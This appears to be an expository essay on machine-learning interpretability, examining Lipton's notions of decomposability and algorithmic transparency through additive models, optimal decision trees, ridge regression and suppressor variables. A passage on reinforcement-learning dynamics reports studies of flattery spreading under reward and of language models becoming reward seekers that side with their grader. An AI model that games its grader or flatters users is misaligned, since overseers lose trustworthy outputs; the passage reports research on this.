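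A calculation fails the test of decomposability if its result has no meaning. For example, a hidden unit in a neural network might compute 0.4 × age − 1.3 × potassium + 0.7 × heart rate. A doctor knows what all three inputs are, but medicine has no name for the total. A linear model also adds up different kinds of quantities, but each weight converts a feature into the outcome's unit of measurement, so every subtotal is a partial prediction. The hidden unit's total has no such unit of measurement, because its effect depends on the layers that follow. The result of a hidden unit can have a meaning, though. If the inputs to the six-weight network described earlier were a household's spending and income, its first hidden unit would compute how much the household overspent. Whether large networks contain many such units is an empirical question.

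### A tree on pixels

A shallow tree that recognises handwritten digits is a good test case. Each image has 28 by 28 pixels, and the features are their 784 brightness values. The tree might test whether the pixel in row 15, column 11 is brighter than 120, then test two more pixels and name a digit. Three yes-or-no tests allow at most eight answers for ten digits, and a tree of this size gets only about half of the images right. But anyone with the brightness values can follow it in seconds, so it is as simulatable as the iris tree.

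Each input is the brightness of a known spot, and the comparison with 120 is easy to understand, but nobody can state why a bright pixel at that spot should count towards a 7. If the writer had placed the digit two pixels further to the right, a person would see the same digit, but the test would check another part of the stroke or miss it. A petal's length, by contrast, stays the same wherever the flower is in the photograph. The only explanation for the pixel test is that it separated the training images well.

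Features that people can name, such as a digit's width, height and number of corners, would make each test readable. But they may leave out much of what distinguishes the digits, and a three-test tree built on them can classify as few as a third of the images correctly.

In a linear model on the same pixels, a single weight is as meaningless as a single pixel test. But plotting all the weights for the digit 0 as a coloured 28 by 28 grid shows a ring of positive weights around a negative centre. Together the weights have a meaning that none of them has alone, as with the two weights for age. A definition that checks parts one at a time therefore depends on what counts as one part, and Lipton does not say how to divide a model up.

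### Engineered inputs and raw ones

Linear models often need heavily processed inputs to compete with deep networks. Lipton therefore argues that choosing between them often means trading off algorithmic transparency, where linear models do better, against decomposability, where networks do better. He cites his own work with colleagues on medical records, in which linear models came close to a recurrent neural network only with hand-engineered features.

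Meaningful inputs are not enough for decomposability by Lipton's own definition, so this is not a trade-off. A network that takes in a patient's age and blood pressure unchanged has meaningful inputs, but its thousands of weights and subtotals may have no meaning. The pixel tree shows that raw inputs may not be meaningful in the relevant way. The network's advantage is therefore confined to one of the three levels and exists only for some kinds of data. Lipton himself claims little more than this, since he says only that meaningful inputs make post-hoc reasoning about a network sensible.

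Engineering features can also add meaning. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, describe a project to detect clouds in satellite images of the Arctic, where cloud and ice look alike. The researchers designed three features with advice from climate scientists, and a simple classifier using only those features was accurate. In another of the paper's examples, an automatic method reduced images of gene activity in fruit-fly embryos to 21 patterns, which biologists could recognise as regions where organs later form. Processed features have meaning when they match concepts that the intended readers already have, and the amount of processing is a poor guide to whether they do.

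### Additive models

Lipton connects decomposability with what Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, called intelligibility. Their subject was the *generalized additive model*, which keeps the original features but replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, such as a price or a probability of death, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. Each $f_j$ is a curve, or *shape function*, that turns the value of feature $j$ into points on a score. The link function $g$ relates the expected outcome to the score. For a price, the score is usually the expected price itself, and for a probability, it is usually the logarithm of the odds. If every curve is a straight line, the result is an ordinary linear or logistic regression. The invented age formula above is a single shape function, so its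 two weights don't need to be interpreted separately.

Lou and colleagues considered these models easy to interpret because they contain no interactions between features. If feature $j$ changes from $a$ to $b$ while the other features stay the same, the score changes by

$$f_j(b)-f_j(a)$$

and no other feature appears in this expression. In the six-weight network, by contrast, adding 1 to $x_1$ raised the output for one input and lowered it for another. With an additive model, a person who wants to know whether the score ever falls as age rises needs to look at only one curve. Only differences along the curve matter, because adding 10 to all of one curve and subtracting 10 from all of another leaves every prediction the same. Researchers usually remove this ambiguity by making each curve average zero over the data.

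*SeqMaestro* (2026), which applies such models to genetic sequences, can therefore show a complete model in ten plots. The software fits each curve as a series of steps, with one height for each range of the feature's values. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) points out that one can rewrite an additive model with stepped curves as a decision tree with at most one level per feature. With ten features and ten steps per curve, the curves have 100 heights in total, while the tree could have ten billion leaves. Both versions make the same predictions, but a reader would have to compare leaves throughout the tree to learn what a single curve shows. Decomposability, like simulatability, therefore depends on how the model is written.

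Additivity does not guarantee that the parts mean anything. *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020), a survey, presents functions that split into one term per feature as a notable class of decomposable functions. But an additive model of the digit images would have 784 curves, each as uninformative as a pixel test. The link function can also be a problem, because a curve on the log-odds scale raises the same difficulty as the weight that Alice and Bob received. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues say that whether an additive model is decomposable depends partly on its link function and partly on whether it includes interactions.

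### What interaction terms take away

Additive models miss any pattern in which the effect of one feature depends on another. In *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) added a small number of terms that each depend on two features. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues used this kind of model, with 46 single-feature terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, to predict deaths from pneumonia. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. The AUC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for random forests (large collections of trees), 0.854 for the purely additive model and 0.858 for the model with pairs.

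Caruana and colleagues regard the pairwise terms as intelligible because a heat map can display each one. Each term can be read this way, but a feature's effect may now be spread over several terms. The age curve rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 at 85. In a model without pairwise terms, an 85-year-old would therefore score about 0.60 higher than an otherwise identical 45-year-old. In this model, age is also paired with respiration rate and with cancer, so the difference depends on both.

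*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) measures the problem on hourly bicycle rentals. In a model with pairwise terms, the hour of the day appeared in one curve and seven heat maps. Moving from 8 to 10 in the morning on a working day lowered the prediction by between 257 and 430 rentals over the middle 90% of cases, and a reader could not have worked out that range from the plots. The paper's alternative gives the hour one curve for working days and another for days off. In that model, the same move lowers the prediction by 353 rentals on every working day and raises it by 134 on every day off.

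A purely additive model has only one curve for the hour, which averages the rush-hour peaks of working days with the midday peak of days off. The curve shows exactly what the model adds to its prediction at 8 in the morning, but it describes neither kind of day well.

### What a part does and what it shows about the world

Readers can easily confuse what a part of a model contributes to the calculation with what they may conclude from it about the model's subject, such as patients or bicycles. A part can have a perfectly clear role in the calculation and still mislead readers about that subject.

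The pneumonia model contains the best-known example. In the mid-1990s, researchers on an earlier project compared several methods on pneumonia patients and found the asthma pattern that Lipton cites, in which aggressive treatment makes asthma look protective. A rule-learning program produced an explicit rule for it. Neural networks were the most accurate method, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The researchers still chose logistic regression because, although they could have corrected the asthma pattern in the network, they could not tell what similar patterns it had learned.

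Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues' model learned the same pattern. The asthma term clearly subtracts from the risk score, and an expert can delete or redraw it without changing the others. This is a strong practical argument for decomposability. But the term looks no different from a sound one, and the researchers recognised the problem because they knew how hospitals treat asthma. They were less sure about two other terms, which lower the predicted risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected the same cause and recommended further investigation.

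Other parts of the model are misleading because an input's familiar name doesn't match what it records. Heart rate is zero for 91% of patients, which means that nobody measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. The data contain no patients with heart rates between 40 and 120 beats per minute, so the flat curve in that range doesn't show that differences there are unimportant. Blood urea nitrogen, a laboratory value related to kidney function, is also zero for most patients, and a zero lowers the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues take this as a sign that doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy, so that part of the curve mostly reflects a doctor's impression rather than a blood measurement.

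Murdoch and colleagues distinguish *descriptive accuracy*, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned, from *predictive accuracy*, which is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. The asthma term does well on both, because its plot is exact and asthma patients in the data did die less often. It misleads only someone who wants to know what will happen if a hospital acts on it, because that depends on causes, which neither kind of accuracy measures.

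Dependence among features widens the gap between a part's role in the model and its meaning. The role stays the same, because the difference between two points on a fitted curve does not depend on how the features are related. But quite different sets of curves can then fit the data about equally well. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) demonstrates this with artificial data in which three features, $X_1$, $X_5$ and $X_6$, directly determine the outcome, apart from random noise. $X_5$ is roughly the square of another feature, $X_3$. An additive model given these three features had an average error of 0.528. When the researchers replaced $X_5$ with $X_3$, the error was 0.539, a difference about as large as the variation between training runs. The second model has a clear curve for $X_3$ and none for $X_5$, so it would predict no change if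 someone altered $X_5$ alone, although the outcome would change.

Even the direction of a feature's effect can depend on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several models that fit about equally well, so that the experts do not take one model's curves as fact. *SeqMaestro* proposes a more direct check where experiments are possible. If a curve jumps at some threshold, biologists can design sequences on either side of it and test in the laboratory whether the effect is a step or a gradual slope.

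### Modularity

Murdoch and colleagues use the word *modularity* for a related property. A model is modular if people can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction-making process independently. Their main example is the additive model, and they say an expert exposed the asthma pattern by inspecting separate modules.

Their definition of modularity is weaker than Lipton's decomposability in one respect, because only a portion of the model has to be interpretable. They count attention mechanisms as giving neural networks limited modularity, though a network with one readable component and millions of unreadable weights is far from decomposable. Modularity is stricter in another respect, because a part must make sense independently of the others. Lipton's example of a decomposable part is a test in a decision tree, whose consequences depend on the tests around it. "Blood pressure over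 150" clearly describes a group of patients, but it may lead to a high risk on one branch and a low risk on another, so such a tree meets Lipton's requirement but is hardly modular.

Murdoch and colleagues also treat the choice of features separately from modularity. This makes it easier to describe the additive model of digit images, whose parts are independent of each other but have no meaning to a reader. Lipton's term "decomposability" covers both conditions, so when a model is called decomposable, readers can't tell which of them someone has checked.

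### How well people read the parts

Few experiments measure decomposability directly. Virgolin and colleagues found no accepted way to measure it. Their survey asked people how a formula behaves as one variable changes. One question was about $5\sqrt{\sin(x-3.14)}$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. The correct answer was that the formula is bounded but not always defined, because for positive $x$ the sine is negative and has no real square root. This tests whether people can work out the effect of one input, which is close to reading a curve, but not whether the sine or the square root has a meaning.

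Rosenberger, Schröppel and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Rashomon Effect*, gave additive models of bicycle rentals to 108 people with at least two years of management experience. After a tutorial on reading the plots, each participant wrote down five insights that a rental company could use. The participants rated the models as highly useful, but their insights averaged less than 2 points out of 6. Most only described the plots, for instance by noting that rentals were busiest on Friday and Saturday. The scale rewarded insights that were specific, related to the business and based on several features, so someone who described one curve accurately would still have scored poorly. The result suggests that people can feel they understand such a model long before they can do much with it.

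The researchers had prepared 92 versions of the model that predicted rentals about equally well but differed in their features, level of detail and interactions. Participants disagreed about which versions were helpful. When the researchers matched versions to individual ratings, 53 people received 44 different versions, but their insights were no better than those of people who received a version at random.

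*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* comes closer to testing whether people read the plots correctly. Twenty-five people answered questions about how the predicted rentals change with the hour, once using separate curves for different kinds of day and once using a curve with heat maps. They got 54% right with the separate curves and 34% with the heat maps. The 13 who described themselves as advanced or expert in machine learning got 65% and 31%, so experience did not help with the heat maps. The study was small, and the researchers did not vary the order of the two formats, so practice may account for some of the difference.

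Neither experiment tested a purely additive model, since every version in Rosenberger and colleagues' study included at least one interaction. But the separate curves are only slightly more complicated than purely additive ones, and people still got almost half of the answers wrong.

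## Algorithmic transparency: whether the training procedure is understood

Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that trains a model, whereas simulatability and decomposability are properties of the finished model. Lipton's example is the linear model. Researchers understand how its training error varies with its weights, and they can prove that training reaches a single solution, even on new datasets. He wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that the usual deep learning training methods would work on a new problem.

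He had in mind models that are retrained automatically. Suppose a hospital refits its risk model every month on the latest records, and nobody checks the new weights before doctors rely on them. The hospital cannot inspect next month's model in advance, so any assurance about it has to come from knowledge of the training procedure.

### What people can prove before seeing the data

Lipton's one-paragraph definition covers several guarantees without separating them. *Convergence* means that training settles on a solution. *Uniqueness* means that only one solution exists, so the starting point cannot affect the result. *Stability* means that a small change in the data, such as one corrected blood test, changes the model only a little.

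A guarantee about new problems is more ambiguous. It could mean that training will find the best-fitting model of its type on any dataset, or that this model will then predict well. The theory of linear models guarantees only the first. On the bicycle data, training will find the best-fitting straight line for the hour of the day, but no straight line can describe two rush hours.

The proofs for linear models rest on *convexity*. A function $f$ of the weights is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph:

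$$f\big(tu+(1-t)v\big)\ \le\ t\,f(u)+(1-t)\,f(v)\qquad\text{for } 0\le t\le 1$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are two settings of the weights. A convex error surface looks like a bowl or a trough. Any point lower than its surroundings is also the lowest overall, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck in a poor solution. The function is *strictly convex* if the left side is smaller than the right whenever $u$ and $v$ differ and $t$ is strictly between 0 and 1. It then has at most one lowest point, because if there were two, the point halfway between them would be lower than both.

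Ridge regression, which Tibshirani compared with the lasso, has a strictly convex objective. In its usual form, it adds a penalty on squared weights to the squared error:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2,\qquad \lambda>0$$

(The constant drops out if every feature and the outcome average zero.) To see what the penalty does, imagine a dataset that contains the same feature twice under different names. Without the penalty, only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. If the best sum is 4, then weights of 4 and 0 fit exactly as well as 2 and 2, or 10 and −6. The error surface is a trough with a flat floor. The penalty adds 16λ, 8λ and 136λ to these three options, so it favours equal weights, and it also pulls their sum slightly below 4. It curves the floor upwards in every direction, whatever the data look like and even if there are more features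 than patients. The single solution has a formula, in which $X$ is the table of features, $y$ the list of outcomes and $I$ the identity matrix:

$$\hat w=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y$$

The lasso's penalty is convex but not strictly convex, so the lasso can have several solutions.

Convexity does not guarantee that a solution exists. The usual objective for logistic regression is convex, but if every patient over 60 in the data died and everyone else survived, a larger weight on age always improves the fit by moving the predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. No finite weight is best, so the weight keeps growing until training stops. Adding a ridge penalty guarantees a solution, so whether logistic regression has one can depend on a setting that people rarely mention when they call the model interpretable.

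Uniqueness is also different from stability. If the outcomes change by $\Delta y$ and the features stay the same, the ridge weights change by at most

$$\lVert\Delta\hat w\rVert\ \le\ \frac{\lVert\Delta y\rVert}{2\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. With λ = 25, correcting one patient's outcome by one unit moves the whole list of weights by at most 0.1. With λ = 0.0001, the limit is 50. The solution is unique in both cases, but only in the former does the bound offer much reassurance.

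All of this assumes a fixed λ. In practice, people often choose λ by comparing prediction errors on random splits of the data, and a different split can lead to a different λ and therefore different weights. The hospital's monthly procedure includes that choice, so it is less predictable than the step the proofs cover.

### Growing a tree and proving that it is the best one

The method that built the iris tree is *greedy*, meaning that at each point it chooses the test that gives the largest immediate improvement and never revises that choice. It is easy to follow and always finishes. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, it always grows the same tree from the same data. But it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest or most accurate tree.

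An invented example shows how the greedy method can go wrong. Of 100 patients, 25 take drug A, 25 take drug B, 25 take both and 25 take neither. Those who take exactly one drug have a bad reaction. Smokers make up 30 of the 50 patients who react and 20 of the 50 who don't, and are spread evenly across the drug combinations within each group. Splitting on drug A alone doesn't help, because half of the patients who take it react and so do half of those who don't. The same is true of drug B. Splitting on smoking classifies 60% of patients correctly, so the greedy method starts there. Within each branch, either drug alone is still uninformative, so the method either stops at 60% accuracy or continues to a tree with eight leaves. A tree that splits on A and then B classifies every patient correctly with only four.

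Checking every possible tree soon becomes impossible. With ten yes-or-no features, there are more than a billion trees up to three tests deep. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that one version of the problem, minimising the average number of tests, is NP-complete. Finding the smallest tree that fits the data is NP-hard. A method that solved every case of either problem quickly would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. These results concern the worst case, so solvers may still handle many datasets of moderate size.

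Such a solver needs a precise objective. *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, adds a charge for every leaf to the average error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)+C\times\text{number of leaves}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the tree, $z_i$ is one of $n$ training cases, and the loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. With $C=0.01$, the smoking tree scores 0.40 + 0.02 = 0.42, the eight-leaf tree 0.08 and the four-leaf tree 0.04.

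*Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020) introduced GOSDT, which finds a tree with the lowest score and proves that no other tree scores lower. It can do so without examining every tree. In the drug example, once a solver has found the four-leaf tree, it can discard all trees with five or more leaves without examining them, because their leaves alone add at least 0.05 to the score. Practical solvers use more elaborate bounds of this kind. If someone stops GOSDT early, it reports how far its best tree could be from the optimum. On a standard test dataset called Monk 2, the usual greedy algorithm, CART, grew a tree with 16 leaves, and GOSDT returned one with nine.

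The proof covers only the stated objective on the training data. Someone still has to choose $C$ and decide how to turn measurements such as age into yes-or-no features. An optimal tree need not be unique, since asking about drug B before drug A also scores 0.04. It may also put someone through tests that their own prediction did not need. If two different trees have nearly the same score, adding a few patients to the data can change which one the solver returns. So GOSDT guarantees an optimal tree, which greedy growing does not, but it falls short of ridge regression on uniqueness and stability.

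The guarantee also takes a lot of computation. According to the 2021 survey, such solvers could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no features within about ten minutes. In Billa and colleagues' benchmark, which included 79 classification datasets, GOSDT's trees were much smaller than greedy ones but took roughly a hundred times as long to train, and the greedy trees were if anything slightly more accurate.

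*Fast Sparse Decision Tree Optimization via Reference Ensembles* (2021) reduces the search time by using a larger model, a sum of many small trees, to guide the search. On the COMPAS data and a credit dataset, this method reached a given accuracy faster than a commercial solver for optimal trees. Billa and colleagues also used it, with 20 to 40 trees in the guiding model. The guidance weakens the proof that the final tree is optimal. If it rules out a cut-off that the best tree needs, the solver can only prove that its tree is the best of those that remain. A person might then understand the final tree completely but still have to study a much less readable model to find out why the solver returned it.

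### What researchers now know about training neural networks

The error surface of a neural network is generally not convex, as the six-weight network from earlier shows. Swapping its two hidden units, along with the weights into and out of them, leaves every output unchanged, so the swapped network perfectly fits any data that the original does. If the error surface were convex, the weights halfway between the original and swapped weights would also fit that data perfectly. But the halfway network computes $-\max(0,x_1)$, which gives −1 for $x_1=x_2=1$, while the original gives 2.

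Swapping units is harmless because it doesn't change the predictions. A more serious problem with large networks is that two training runs can produce models that fit the same data equally well but make different predictions on new cases.

Theory has advanced since Lipton wrote that researchers did not understand how these methods work. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that a mathematical account of training is emerging and proposes calling it *learning mechanics*. Its evidence includes idealised networks simple enough to solve exactly, and theories that separate the effects of training settings, such as the step size, from the rest of training. One well-known idealisation is a network with infinitely wide layers. Under suitable conditions, it trains like a linear model with a fixed set of features, so the convex theory applies to it. Real networks are finite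 and change their features as they learn, which is a large part of why they are useful. The theory is still incomplete, and the paper lists important open problems.

Much of the progress concerns the *loss*, the number that training is meant to reduce. Developers of language models use *scaling laws*, formulas fitted to smaller training runs, to forecast the loss of a larger model before they train it. A good forecast of the loss may give little information about what the model will learn. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s, for example, knew that their neural networks were accurate but still worried about hidden patterns, and a perfect forecast of accuracy would not have eased that worry.

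The same gap appears in *reinforcement learning*, now a standard stage in training language models. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studied eight models and seven training algorithms, and found that the part of the weight change responsible for nearly all the improvement in reasoning has a very simple form and grows almost linearly. Its method predicts the final weights from an early stretch of training, and the predicted weights keep over 96% of the reasoning performance. Because the forecast needs the first part of the run, it can't guarantee the result before training begins. It also predicts the values of the weights without predicting what else they make the model do.

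*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) studies that remaining question using an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. An answer's quality determined its reward, and some answers also had a trait that the reward ignored. Training spread the trait when it tended to occur in good answers and suppressed it when it tended to occur in bad ones. The reward rule was the same throughout, so no one could predict from the rule alone whether the trait would spread.

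They also derived an equation for the change. For a trait that is visible in the answers themselves, it is

$$\Delta T=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

where $T$ is the average level of the trait and $s$ is how strongly a given answer shows it. The ratio $\omega$ is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and one update makes each of these 1.5 times as likely. The covariance is the average of $\omega s$ minus the average of $\omega$ times the average of $s$, or 0.2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.1, so flattery rises from 20% to 30%. Biologists know this as the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population.

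Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters, which they rewarded only for correct answers to arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer that was sometimes wrong. Estimates from the equation closely matched the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. The equation was almost certain to hold because it follows from the definitions, but the experiment shows that researchers can estimate its terms well from a sample of answers. However, $\omega$ compares the model before and after an update, so the equation accounts for a change that has already happened. Predicting the change would require knowing $\omega$ beforehand.

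When a trait is measured inside the network, the equation has a second term, because an update can change how the network represents the trait. Soubki and colleagues removed this term by freezing the layers they measured. In an ordinary training run, researchers would have to show that they were still measuring the same trait.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further towards explaining causes. Its framework, *trait selection decomposition*, measures which pressures in training make a trait more common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups. It predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as working out what the grader will reward. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy mathematical model, reaches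 a similar conclusion. Even if this reward-seeking is very rare at the start of training in the model, enough variety lets it dominate by the end. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

These recent predictions address what a model learns, which the theory of the loss leaves out, but they concern only broad tendencies. Van der Weij and colleagues themselves write that qualitative arguments still dominate the discussion of how traits spread. The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Researchers at Apollo and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that OpenAI's model o3 sided more with its grader as reinforcement learning went on. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. This was one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the original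 result, but no existing theory predicted whether the effect would appear in Olmo.

The starting point may explain some of these differences. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* examines how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects the outcome, including "rich-get-richer" dynamics. A behaviour that the model rarely produces is rarely rewarded, so a behaviour that starts out slightly more common than others can increase its lead. In ridge regression, by contrast, the starting point does not affect the solution.

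### Understanding the training without the model, and the reverse

Two thought experiments distinguish algorithmic transparency from the other kinds. In the first, ridge regression uses a million features that a computer generates at random, each the cosine of an arbitrary mixture of a patient's measurements. Engineers use similar random features to approximate methods that require more computation. Once the features are drawn, training has exactly one solution, the formula above gives it, and the stability bound holds. Yet nobody could interpret the resulting model, because each weight belongs to a quantity with no name, and the two million multiplications and additions behind one prediction would take a person more than six weeks of nonstop work at two seconds per step.

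A contractor might give a clinic a five-line scorecard found by a search program whose workings the contractor cannot explain. The scorecard assigns two points for age over 70, two for an earlier stroke, one for smoking and one for diabetes, with a warning at four points or more. A nurse can apply it in seconds and say what each line means, but nobody can say why it includes diabetes and not blood pressure, whether a better scorecard exists, or whether the program would return anything similar next year.

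The clinic can test the card on new patients, and if the card performs well and never changes, how it was produced makes little practical difference. Its origin matters more if the contractor's only evidence comes from the data that the program searched. A program that tried a million cards on 200 patients would probably find one that looked good by luck, and no one could tell this from reading the card's five lines. The card's origin also matters if the clinic intends to run the program again every year.

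Suppose a certified solver and a training procedure that people don't understand return exactly the same scorecard. The model is the same in both cases, but people understand only how the solver produced it. Algorithmic transparency therefore cannot be a property of the model alone. This makes it an odd component of *inherent* interpretability, which people are supposed to find by looking at the model itself.

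### How the term changed its meaning

Later surveys often use the term differently. Lipton's definition concerns training, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to understand how the model produces an output from its input. They still use Lipton's example of a linear model, which they say qualifies because people can understand its error surface and therefore know how the model will act in every situation. But the error surface relates possible weights to the training error, so a person could know its shape perfectly without knowing what the fitted model predicts for anyone.

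Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, mix the two meanings under one definition. They define algorithmic transparency as the ability to understand the procedure a model goes through to generate its output. Their positive example is *k-nearest neighbours*, because the steps of a prediction are clear. The model stores the training cases and classifies a new one by a vote among the most similar. Their negative example is the neural network, because its training objective is elusive and its solution is only approximate. In their 2026 benchmark, Billa and colleagues leave training out of the definition and call a model algorithmically transparent if the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny.

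Nearest neighbours helps to hide the change, because it passes either way. Its training consists of storing the data, so there is nothing about convergence to prove. Other cases come apart:

| Case | Is the training procedure understood? | Is the path from input to output open? |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours with published data | Yes | Yes |
| Ridge regression on a million random features, published | Yes | Yes |
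| Ridge regression with secret weights | Yes | No |
| Five-line scorecard from an unexplained search | No | Yes |
| Large neural network with published weights | Only in part | Yes, taken literally |

On a literal reading of the newer definition, the neural network in the last row should qualify, because anyone with its weights can inspect every multiplication between input and output. But the surveys by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues and by Belle and Papantonis exclude it by going back to how it is trained.

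The change also explains why Barredo Arrieta and colleagues could nest the three levels. If algorithmic transparency means knowing how the model gets from input to output, then anyone who can work through a model has it automatically. This does not hold in Lipton's sense, as the five-line scorecard shows. The newer sense also makes the term a label for models that are too large to meet the other two definitions. In Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' summary of model types, a linear model is simulatable when it is small, decomposable when it is larger, and only algorithmically transparent when people need mathematical tools to analyse it. Lipton's guarantees do not weaken as a model grows, since ridge regression has one solution whether it has three features or a million.

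The label can therefore mislead people. A vendor can truthfully call a scorecard algorithmically transparent because its scoring rule is public, while the buyer takes this to mean that next year's retraining will be predictable. Billa and colleagues list nearest neighbours and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, under algorithmic transparency; linear regression under decomposability; and GOSDT under simulatability. A hospital that looked under algorithmic transparency for a model to retrain every month would not find linear regression, which is Lipton's own example, or GOSDT, a tree solver that proves its results.

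## Sparse linear models with correlated features

A lasso model with a few features nearly has all three properties. A person can work out its predictions by hand, each weight belongs to a named feature, and training solves a convex problem. But when features are correlated, a weight may not reflect the strength of the association between its feature and the outcome, even in a model with only two terms, though readers usually interpret it that way.

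### A weight on a feature unrelated to the target

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, show the problem with two measurements. Let $s$ be the quantity to predict and $d$ a disturbance that is independent of it, and let

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

Then $x_1-x_2=(s+d)-d=s$, so a linear model with weights of 1 and −1 predicts $s$ exactly. But $x_2$ consists only of the disturbance, so on its own it doesn't help predict $s$. It improves prediction by cancelling the noise in $x_1$, and statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. If $s$ and $d$ have equal variance, the best linear model without $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, which leaves half the variance of $s$ unexplained.

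Rescaling the features, as in the prostate example, does not solve the problem. With equal variances, the rescaled weights are about 1.4 and −1, and their magnitudes get closer as $x_1$ gets noisier.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, while normal blood pressure rises with age. Suppose, with invented numbers, that normal pressure is 100 plus half a person's age, and that the risk depends only on the excess over it:

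$$\text{excess}=\text{blood pressure}-0.5\times\text{age}-100$$

At a pressure of 135, a 30-year-old has an excess of 20 and a 70-year-old has none. If the excess has the same distribution at every age, young and old people get the disease equally often, yet age has a negative weight. The weight means that among people with the same blood pressure, the older ones are less at risk, but a reader might conclude that older people are less at risk overall.

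The same thing can happen with sex or ethnicity, where a misreading may have legal consequences. Suppose a hiring test underrates one group by 10 points relative to its members' later job performance. An accurate model adds 10 points for members of that group. If an auditor objects to this weight and deletes it, the model's predictions for the group will be 10 points too low. Haufe and colleagues therefore argue that a non-zero weight on a protected attribute is not enough to tell whether the model exploits the attribute or removes its influence from the output.

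The lasso does not reliably remove suppressors. In its penalty form, which is equivalent to the budget described earlier, it minimises half the average squared error plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute weights. If $s$ and $d$ each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and nobody rescales the features, the quantity to minimise is

$$\tfrac12\big[(1-w_1)^2+(w_1+w_2)^2\big]+\lambda\big(|w_1|+|w_2|\big)$$

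and the best weights are

$$w_1=1-2\lambda,\qquad w_2=-(1-3\lambda)\qquad\text{for }\lambda<\tfrac13$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, the weights are 0.8 and −0.7, and the model explains 95% of the variance of $s$. The weight on $x_2$ reaches zero only at $\lambda=1/3$, where the model explains just 44%, so a penalty strong enough to remove the suppressor also makes the predictions much less accurate.

Haufe and colleagues accept that a sparse model leaves fewer features to investigate, but point out that any remaining feature could be a suppressor. They say the same applies to generalized additive models. Features with no relation to the target are an extreme case, but a weakly related feature can get a large weight for the same reason.

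### A weight that changes sign

Lipton warns that the weights of a linear model can be "fragile with respect to feature selection and pre-processing". His flu example, with invented numbers, illustrates how this can happen. Suppose vaccination lowers the risk of flu by 2 percentage points, old age raises it by 5, and old people make up 80% of the vaccinated and 20% of the unvaccinated.

| | Risk if young | Risk if old | Share who are old | Average risk |
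|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccinated | 2% | 7% | 80% | 6% |
| Unvaccinated | 4% | 9% | 20% | 5% |

A linear model with both features gives vaccination a weight of −2. A model without age can only compare the averages in the last column, so its weight is

$$-2+5\times(0.8-0.2)=+1$$

The second term is the effect of age multiplied by the difference in the share of old people. The weight on vaccination is zero when that difference is exactly 40 percentage points and positive when it is larger. When the weight is zero, a lasso fitted without age would drop vaccination, even though the vaccine protects everyone who takes it.

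Vaccinated people in this population catch flu more often, so the weight of +1 is right for predicting flu from vaccination status alone but wrong for deciding whether to get vaccinated.

If the data include age, the lasso gives vaccination the correct sign here, at least with equal numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated people. As the penalty decreases from a level at which both weights are zero, age enters the model first, and vaccination enters later with a negative weight. At intermediate penalties, age is the only feature in the model, so a reader might conclude that the vaccine does nothing.

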